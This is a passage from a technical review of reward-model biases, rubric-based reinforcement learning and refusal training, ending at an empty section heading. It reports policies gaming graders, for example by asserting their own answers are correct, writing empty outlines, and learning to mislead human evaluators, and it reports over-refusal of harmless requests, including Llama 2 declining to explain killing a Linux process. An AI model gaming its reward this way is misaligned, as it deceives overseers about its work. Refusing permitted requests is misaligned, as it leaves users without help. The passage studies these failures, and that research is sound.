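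Two other audits that Lamparth and colleagues describe support the general finding. Liu and colleagues (2025) built RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing length or formatting. The top-ranked reward model chose the better answer 89.0 percent of the time when style favoured it, 74.7 percent when the styles matched, and 46.6 percent when style favoured the worse answer. Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length and tested 17 features on a recent reward model. It rewarded ten features that a stronger language model disfavoured, including a made-up quotation from a named official, which makes an answer seem well sourced and is considerably worse than an unnecessary disclaimer.

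### Single words and internal features

Both designs can only find preferences that a researcher thought to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by testing every possible one-token answer, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this for the best and the worst thing ever.

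Most tokens scored badly on both questions, or well on only one. A few scored well on both, including "depends", which is non-committal, and "impossible", which reads like a refusal. Christian and colleagues also used an automated search to find longer answers that one 2-billion-parameter model scored highly. Answers that stressed how subjective the question was did well for both the best and the worst thing, especially the worst. Such a reward model would give a policy some reward for saying that there is no simple answer. However, the evidence is thin, because "depends" is a sensible reply to a question about the best thing ever, and nobody had people rate the same replies.

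Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive each word was, this held for eight of the ten models on the worst-thing question but only two on the best-thing question. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit the tendency from the language models they are built on. It might raise the scores of stock phrases, which consist of common words, but a word's frequency is not the same as a phrase's.

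Reward models also differ in their preferences. For the greatest thing ever, one model ranked "love" highest, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest. When the ten models ranked several thousand people, things and concepts, the rank correlation averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the votes on a public ranking site. The models ranked "Black people" far lower than the site's users did. Christian and colleagues think that names of minority groups may appear often in the rejected, unsafe examples used to teach harmlessness. If so, the reward models learned to give the words themselves low scores, and a policy trained on those scores could seem careful while avoiding subjects for no good reason.

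According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that answers exploiting a reward model's preference for length produce nearly the same pattern in its internal computations as answers exploiting its preference for flattery. A detector trained on one kind of answer could find the other, and a policy optimised to exploit one preference also exploited the other more. A reward model may therefore have something like a general representation of an agreeable, thorough answer, which would make it difficult to remove one marker without affecting related ones.

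### The conflict over hedging

A hedge lowers the confidence an answer expresses, as in "these two medicines may interact, but I'm not certain". Lamparth and colleagues cite two studies, by Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in which human raters in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking and colleagues, 2024) found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. This held when the researchers manipulated the assertiveness themselves, so subtler mistakes in assertive answers can't fully explain the result.

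Reward models seem to have learned this preference. In tests by Leng and colleagues (2025), otherwise identical answers scored higher when they ended with a higher stated confidence. Fein and colleagues (2026) found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

Raters who can't check the facts will often be right to distrust hedged answers. Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed that language models hedge and elaborate more when uncertain, and that these longer answers tend to be worse. This distrust becomes harmful once a policy optimises against it, because the policy can drop the hedge without learning the fact. The comparison by Fein and colleagues is the most worrying because the hedged answer there was the correct one.

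The evidence that raters and reward models prefer caution comes mostly from other situations. OpenAI's labelers, who were instructed to reward epistemic humility, seem to have favoured hedges. The reward model in *SEAL*, whose training data were partly about harmful requests, rewarded refusals. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that preferred answers across several preference datasets were significantly more validating and more indirect than rejected ones. Indirectness isn't the same as uncertainty, but this finding is hard to reconcile with a general preference for blunt assertion.

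These results are compatible if the favoured marker depends on the request. In answer to a trivia question, a hedge suggests that the assistant doesn't know the answer. When a user asks for help with something dangerous, the alternative to a cautious answer may be a harmful one, and raters are told to prefer caution. A single coefficient for hedging, averaged over both kinds of request, could be positive, negative or near zero depending on the mix.

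Cautious phrases also differ in whether they express doubt about the answer. "I may be wrong about this interaction" does, while "check with your pharmacist" refers the user elsewhere without making the warning less certain. The tests from 2025 and 2026 show fairly clearly that reward models tend to give lower scores for the first kind of phrase, at least on factual questions. They don't establish whether referrals raise or lower scores. Finding out would require counterfactual pairs, in which the same answers appear with and without each phrase, on both harmless and risky requests, with informed raters and several reward models judging all of them.

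### Repairs and their side effects

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation to train away unwanted preferences that an audit had found in reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the feature appeared only in the rejected one. They then trained the reward models further on these new pairs and some ordinary ones.

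The correction reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and hardly changed their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The reward models hadn't favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so the correction made them too strict on both.

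The same mistake could happen with disclaimers. If every new pair put the disclaimer on the losing answer, the reward model would learn to mark down disclaimers even when they accompany a warning. The training data would also need pairs in which the better answer has a disclaimer. Bu and colleagues (2025) measured a similar problem with length. Two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length also more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

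Ye and colleagues proposed adding a penalty during reward-model training to correct for several shortcuts at once. The penalty brought the correlation between the score and three measured shortcuts close to zero. Lamparth and colleagues object that this result comes from a fixed set of answers and doesn't show what happens once a policy is trained, or answers are selected, for high scores.

Lamparth and colleagues tested that objection on a length correction by Huang and colleagues (2025). The correction fits a curve across many prompts to predict an answer's score from its length, then subtracts the prediction from the score. Averaged over five reward models, it cut the strength of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Lamparth and colleagues then used each reward model for best-of-n selection, with 64 answers to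 each prompt. This compares only answers to the same prompt, so they also measured the correlation within prompts. Their second test set was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama RM-RB2, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
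| Skywork Qwen, 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |

On AlpacaEval, the link with length became stronger in three of the four recent models, but it now favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, it became stronger in all four and favoured longer answers. Only the older model improved on both.

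An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one prompt gets answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another gets answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting that trend removes the overall correlation, but the two answers to each prompt, which had been tied, now differ by 0.8 points in favour of the shorter one. If long answers mostly came from hard problems with low scores, the same correction would favour longer answers instead.

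The correction did modest practical damage. Answers chosen with corrected scores won between 48.2 and 51.2 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons against answers chosen with uncorrected scores, significantly below half for two reward models and above it for two. The largest drop in GSM8K accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. Lamparth and colleagues used one untuned setting of the correction throughout, so tuning it might reduce the damage.

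A second correction, by Fein and colleagues, worked better. Fein co-wrote both papers. The method compares a reward model's internal state on long and short answers to the same prompt, and removes the direction in which they differ. On AlpacaEval, it weakened the link between length and score within each prompt for all five models. The chosen answers improved for four of them, but the fifth model's win rate fell to 46.2 percent. Comparing answers to the same prompt seems sensible for disclaimers too, since they are more common in answers to medical questions than in recipes.

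Successfully correcting for one marker may shift the pressure to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, and at the strongest setting its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Its stated confidence on trivia questions rose from 80 to 84 percent, while its accuracy fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, both stayed near their original levels. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower, but they didn't count hedges. They also had some reason to expect more sycophancy. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to people describing personal conflicts, those that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter. However, the trained model showed no significant change in sycophancy.

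Attempts to improve a reward model can also make it favour refusals. In another 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues gave less weight to some training pairs to improve a reward model's results on RM-Bench. Its accuracy on one of the benchmark's easier safety subsets fell by about 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, compliant answer was preferred to a short refusal. Giving these pairs less weight shifted the reward model towards short refusals of harmless requests.

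Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably separate a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true value of every answer. The same repair to the same reward model can pass an audit and still affect different starting policies differently. The researchers recommend optimising against the repaired scorer and then counting the markers the repair wasn't meant to affect. None of the 30 repair papers they surveyed did enough of this to rule out that the problem had moved. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer than most, since they measured refusals of harmless requests under best-of-n selection. Their repair raised the refusal rate by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points at every n they tried.

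## What models learn when these scores are optimised

An audit can show that a scorer overrates a phrase, but only a training run can show whether a policy will exploit the mistake. The policy might also find a weakness that no auditor thought to test. However, many features of the answers change together during training, so it is hard to tell which of them raised the reward.

Most of the recent experiments use rubrics. During training, an LLM grader marks which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets, and researchers then use stronger judges to check its decisions. If the grader's scores keep rising while the stronger judges' scores stall or fall, the model being trained has probably learned to write answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

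### A weak grader and a strong one

Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran the most detailed of these experiments for *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Every prompt had its own rubric. The grader marks each criterion k as met (gₖ = 1) or not met (gₖ = 0), and the reward is

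R = [ Σ(wₖ > 0) wₖ·gₖ + Σ(wₖ < 0) |wₖ|·(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

where wₖ is the criterion's weight. The first sum rewards features that an answer should have, and the second rewards the absence of features it shouldn't have. All the weights in their data were positive, so in practice the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met. Suppose naming the drug interaction is worth 6 points and recommending a pharmacist is worth 2. The bare disclaimer should then score 2/8, or 0.25. It scores 1 if the grader mistakes its remarks about being careful with medicines for a warning about the interaction.

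The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) was not used in training. When grading answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects.

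Mahmoud and colleagues then measured what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the grader credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The starting levels probably include some noise, because a grader that judges borderline answers inconsistently will keep "newly" crediting some of them. The rise is therefore better evidence than the starting levels that the policy was learning to exploit the weak grader.

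Training with the weak grader improved the model by the rubric's own standard. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's score kept climbing. Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then falling to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316 on HealthBench. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern of over-optimisation for reward models. On both the panel's score and HealthBench, the over-optimised model still beat the original.

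The panel can be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The strong grader scored about 80 in both subjects, so it matched the experts as well as the panel did. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits in the strong grader's runs. The weak grader scored only a few points lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. An auditor could easily have accepted that difference on ordinary answers, and only training showed how much a policy could exploit it.

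The team repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and got almost the same result. The exploitation rate started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, though the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. But 32 billion parameters is small next to the leading commercial assistants, and most policies in the other rubric experiments have 8 billion or fewer. Compute costs also limited the team to one run per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

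### Three kinds of grading error

By the panel's standard, the graders wrongly credited 53,447 criteria across the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three groups.

In 36 percent of cases, the criterion required several things and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for a warning and the reason for it, and the answer might contain only the warning. In 35 percent, the grader credited something that the answer had only implied, or accepted a main claim without the support that the criterion required. In the remaining 29 percent, the grader accepted something related to the required claim instead of the claim itself. For example, an answer that only advises care when combining medicines could earn credit for naming an interaction.

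The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies produced more and more of the near misses that both graders tend to accept, and don't seem to have discovered a single trick. Language models sorted the errors, so the percentages are approximate.

In one published example of these errors, the criterion required the answer to explain why a recommendation was necessary, but the grader checked only that the answer made one. A grader making the same error on a medical referral would give "See a doctor" full credit even if the rubric also asked which symptoms make the visit urgent.

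### Rubrics that reward presence

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained on the strong grader's scores. When the panel's judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same judges compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

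| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 percent rewarded correctness in general or the absence of something unwanted. Anticipating every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should contain. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model on rubrics with a different balance.

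In the same rubrics, criteria for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, carried 8.4 percent of the weight. The share of these criteria that answers met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, the largest increase of any category. The share for specific factual statements started at a similar level, 21.1 percent, but rose only to 33.7 percent, so disclaimers were apparently easier to learn.

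The increase was much smaller than the amplification formula predicts. These runs used a KL penalty with a β of 0.01. If a single disclaimer criterion made up 8.4 percent of the reward, the formula would multiply the odds of a disclaimer by e^8.4, or about 4,400, so nearly every answer would have one. A real run can apparently end far short of the formula's optimum.

As disclaimers became more common, the safety rating fell slightly. Judges were told to look for appropriate caveats, so extra disclaimers should have raised the rating if they had any effect. The disclaimers could still have been useful, because false claims may have lowered the rating at the same time. On HealthBench questions, the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 45 to 56 percent, while the safety rating hardly moved (5.11 to 5.14). These runs therefore meet the second part of the test for an empty marker, that training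 makes it more frequent, but there was no comparison run without the disclaimer criteria. The only evidence on the third part is a judge's opinion of safety, with no information about what happened to users.

The preference for the original model also depends on the judges' instructions. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer with many items and several errors below a short, accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

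### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some models have learned to claim that an answer is good instead of improving it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to prepare a small model for rubric training. In the first, the model imitated complete answers by a larger teacher model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. In the second, the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

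On science questions, the model that had imitated complete answers increasingly wrote that its answers were correct or met the criteria. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2 percent of its answers, compared with 1.7 percent for the other version. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, that "The argument is factual", and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long. The grader gave this answer full marks. The other version wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

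Wang and colleagues had the same grader regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of it had depended on the more lenient grading. The other version's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but it could not have fallen much, because only about 2 percent of that version's answers were flagged and regraded.

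A separate comparison avoided this problem by having GPT-4o-mini judge every answer by similar rules. On held-out science questions, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 after imitation and 0.829 after the other preparation. The size of the collapse therefore seems to depend on the judge, the point in training, or both.

The researchers suspect that the claims came from the teacher's answers and that reinforcement learning then amplified them because the grader wrongly counted them as evidence. If so, two of the four routes combined, with the policy first copying the marker and the scorer's error then rewarding it. When they repeated the experiment without telling the teacher to maximise the score, the policy came to write empty outlines of answers instead. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" but gave none,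 and it still scored 30 out of 30. After 896 steps, a simple rule flagged 42.6 percent of answers as outlines, and regrading them cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, but the drop in score suggests that many of the flagged answers were empty.

A disclaimer such as advice to ask a pharmacist can be worth following. An assurance that the argument is factual is just as easy to write, but no reader would want it.

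### Credit that survives deletion

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether a grader's credit depends on an answer's content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each of them in two ways. One edit deleted everything that the criterion required but left the generic statements. The other deleted generic statements and left the required content. Two graders then scored the edited answers, and the table gives the share that kept their credit:

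| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The first edit is roughly equivalent to removing the warning and leaving only the disclaimer. A reliable grader would deduct nearly all the credit, but these graders deducted less than a third. The true figures may be somewhat better, because GPT-5.5 could have missed some of the required content, and some answers may have lacked it from the start.

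In Fan and Yoon's main example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model received credit even though it only noted that guidelines differ by region and gave no schedule. Fan and Yoon report that graders also credit "empty assurances, generic safety advice, or defensive qualifications" when the required content is missing. They don't count how often each of these occurs, though such counts would have been especially useful for judging disclaimers.

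Such mistakes can reverse what a policy learns from an answer. Suppose two of eight answers to the medicine question name the interaction, two are bare disclaimers and four contain neither. If the grader correctly credits only the answers that name the interaction, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training makes the bare disclaimers less likely. If the grader also credits the bare disclaimers, all four credited answers receive +1, and training reinforces the disclaimers as strongly as the answers that name the interaction.

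When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with either of these graders, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of stronger judges fell. In their fix, the grader gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer meets it, contains the required content and has evidence to support it. Only the lowest score counts. They also revise the rubrics and their weights during training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full system scored 13.02 for accuracy on the harder HealthBench questions, compared with 10.56 with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points, but with one run per setting, a difference that small could be due to chance.

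### Convincing human evaluators

People can also mistake convincing answers for correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 points on the programming task.

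Researchers can check the answers to both tasks without asking another judge, so the result is easier to interpret than a disagreement between two language models. But it concerns persuasive arguments and code, not disclaimers, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. A patient reading medical advice probably has the time but may lack the knowledge to spot errors.

### Dropping criteria at random

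Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, they randomly removed some of every rubric's criteria, usually 30 or 50 percent, and scored all answers to the same prompt on the remaining criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then no longer earns a reward at every step.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, also graded the models on questions from other benchmarks. With complete rubrics, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score kept rising to 72 percent. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a fixed bias would shift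 its whole curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change along with the model being trained could still produce that pattern.

The stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter models these scores, in percent:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rubrics | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
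| Half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse results in medicine than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

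Chance could account for some of the smaller gains. Almost every setting had a single run, but the 4-billion-parameter medical model had two runs with half the criteria dropped. Their late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 with complete rubrics, so one run scored 3 points higher and the other scored about the same. The difference in science at 8 billion parameters is more convincing because it is larger.

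The mathematics also gives little reason to expect dropout to eliminate disclaimers. Before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropout shrinks every answer's advantage, averaged over the random subsets, by the same factor. A disclaimer therefore keeps its relative value, and only the noise increases. If a training step drops the criterion for naming the interaction but keeps the one for recommending a pharmacist, the bare disclaimer scores as well as the warning with a disclaimer and better than the plain warning. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion. In medicine, the largest gain was on criteria about the user's situation. With half the criteria dropped, the pass rate on these at the end of training was 44.0 percent, compared with 31.3 percent without dropout. Dropout barely changed the pass rate on communication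 criteria.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes dropout less effective. If one criterion rewards referring the user to a doctor and another rewards recommending professional advice, independent dropout at 50 percent removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together removes both half the time. It improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the 8-billion-parameter models.

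Stopping earlier would have helped more than either version. In science, the model trained on complete rubrics peaked at 67.5 percent, about 10 points above the late average with ordinary dropout. The training reward doesn't reveal the peak, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that does, without using stronger judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. With the weak grader, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer can use the signal to decide when to stop, but not to identify which markers the policy has picked up by then.

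Finding that out would require a more controlled experiment. Yang and colleagues cite one suitable design, CHERRL, in which researchers plant known biases in the judge and detect when the policy starts to exploit them. If they planted a preference for disclaimers, they could track that marker through training. Researchers could also look for weaknesses in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes poor answers that satisfy the rubric and another revises the rubric to catch them. This could catch a bare disclaimer that earns full marks, but only if the first model happens to write one.

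## How refusal templates are trained and when they misfire

Mahmoud and colleagues used medical rubrics that called for disclaimers, and the trained models wrote more of them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI similarly listed what a refusal should contain and turned the list into a reward.

Some researchers wanted more control than human ratings had given them. In one of their experiments, some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

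### The recipe for a refusal

The written policy has three response types. If a user asks for criminal advice or hateful content, the assistant should give a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that it can't help. If a user talks about wanting to self-harm, the assistant should give a soft refusal, in which it declines to give methods but responds to the person's emotional state. It should comply with harmless requests, including those on sensitive subjects.

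A language model grades each response against a list of 21 propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology." The table shows how some of them count:

| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Short apology | Required | No rule |
| Apology that acknowledges the user's feelings | No rule | Required |
| Statement of inability to help | Required | Desired |
| Encouragement to seek professional help | Undesired | Required |
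| Disclaimer | No rule | Desired |
| Links or other resources | No rule | Undesired |
| Judgemental language | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

In a soft refusal, a statement of inability counted as a safe refusal if an apology came with it.

The grader gives a probability that each proposition is true. The method also multiplies related probabilities to estimate how likely a response is to be ideal overall. If the grader is 95 percent sure of the apology, 98 percent sure of the statement of inability and 90 percent sure that the response adds nothing else, the product is about 0.84, before other conditions and rescaling. The total reward is

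R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of the probabilities and each w is its weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with forbidden content. An algorithm then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, better responses outscored worse ones by at least one point.

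Some kinds of wording were easier to grade than substance. On hand-labelled responses, the largest grader was right 99.1 percent of the time about disclaimers, but only 82.9 percent about full compliance with the request.

Further runs show that the reward did more than the examples to maintain the formula. After a mid-sized model had imitated ideal responses, 56.2 percent of its hard refusals had the ideal style. This fell to zero when reinforcement learning continued with only the helpfulness score, and rose to 76.7 percent with the rule-based reward. A model trained on the rule-based reward without the ideal examples still reached 61.7 percent. However, the graded propositions also defined the style measure, so these figures show only that the model learned the style the rules specified.

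### Safety and needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared the rule-based model with one trained on human safety ratings and one trained only to be helpful. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
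| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

When asked for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model trained on human ratings apologised and said it couldn't assist, while the rule-based model answered the question.

OpenAI's headline figure is an F1 score that combines the two columns. The rule-based model scores 97.1 and the human-feedback model 91.7, which is lower than the 95.8 for the model without safety training. The score gives equal weight to needless refusals and unsafe answers, which few developers would accept for dangerous requests.

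The rule-based model made fewer needless refusals than the human-feedback model but was less safe. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.8 percent of the rule-based model's responses to 790 harmful prompts from real chat logs, compared with 1.2 percent for the human-feedback model. Both rates were far below the 14.3 percent for the model trained only for helpfulness.

None of these measures covers what happens to the user after a refusal. In one example from Mu and colleagues, a user asks about suicide, and the response they rated ideal offers sympathy, suggests seeing a mental health professional and declines the request. They rated another response lower because it gave the number of a US hotline. Penalising such details stops the assistant from giving people abroad a number they can't use, but it also withholds the number from people in the United States who could call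 it.

### Killing a process

A model that refuses every request will never give dangerous instructions, so a test of refusals needs harmless requests too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful questions for comparison. Some of the harmless questions use double meanings or figures of speech, and others are about video games or historical events. For example, "kill a Python process" means to stop a running program, and its harmful counterpart is "kill a person".

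A well-known failure of this kind came from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the model's reply to a user who asked how to kill a Linux process. The model refused to give advice on harming "Linux processes or any other living being" and said that ending a process was unethical. It then recommended reading the documentation and ended with a warning about unauthorised termination. It mentioned the `kill` command, which stops a process, but only in a list of tools for gathering information. The reply contains a moral objection, an alternative and a disclaimer, but doesn't answer the question.

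Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand, partly because automatic counting can misclassify a sympathetic "I'm sorry" as a refusal. In a partial refusal, the model declines and then answers anyway, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time.

| Model, 2023 | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused |
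|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Mistral's model answered nearly all the harmless questions, but also most of the harmful ones. If the test had included only harmless questions, the model would have seemed the best of the five at deciding when to refuse.

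Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the idea in *OR-Bench*. A language model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the rewrites were safe. The resulting benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, plus 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

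Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because models had refused them, so refusal rates on them exaggerate how often users meet refusals. Some of these prompts may also deserve refusal. They estimate that about 1.8 percent of prompts that pass the vote could still be harmful, and selecting the refused ones probably raises that share.

### Refusals in 2026

Newer models do much better on tests like these. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8 percent of OR-Bench's hard prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a total refusal rate of 23.6 percent for Claude Opus 5. A separate classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts before the model saw them, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent.

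Specialised subjects still produce high refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models 12 harmless biology prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 percent. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 items from RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. The three other models in the study, including two older Claude models, refused none. All of Fable 5's refusals on this test were blocks that returned no text, so they contained no apology or disclaimer that training could have rewarded.

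*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, found that four Claude models refused 41 to 80 percent of items. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 coding items but only 11 of 334 games. Coding requests can be more dangerous than games, so these figures don't show how many refusals were mistakes.

Small changes in presentation can still greatly affect how often a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first, even though the options were the same. The cause is unknown because the safety filter returns no reason for its refusals.

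### Why harmless requests get refused

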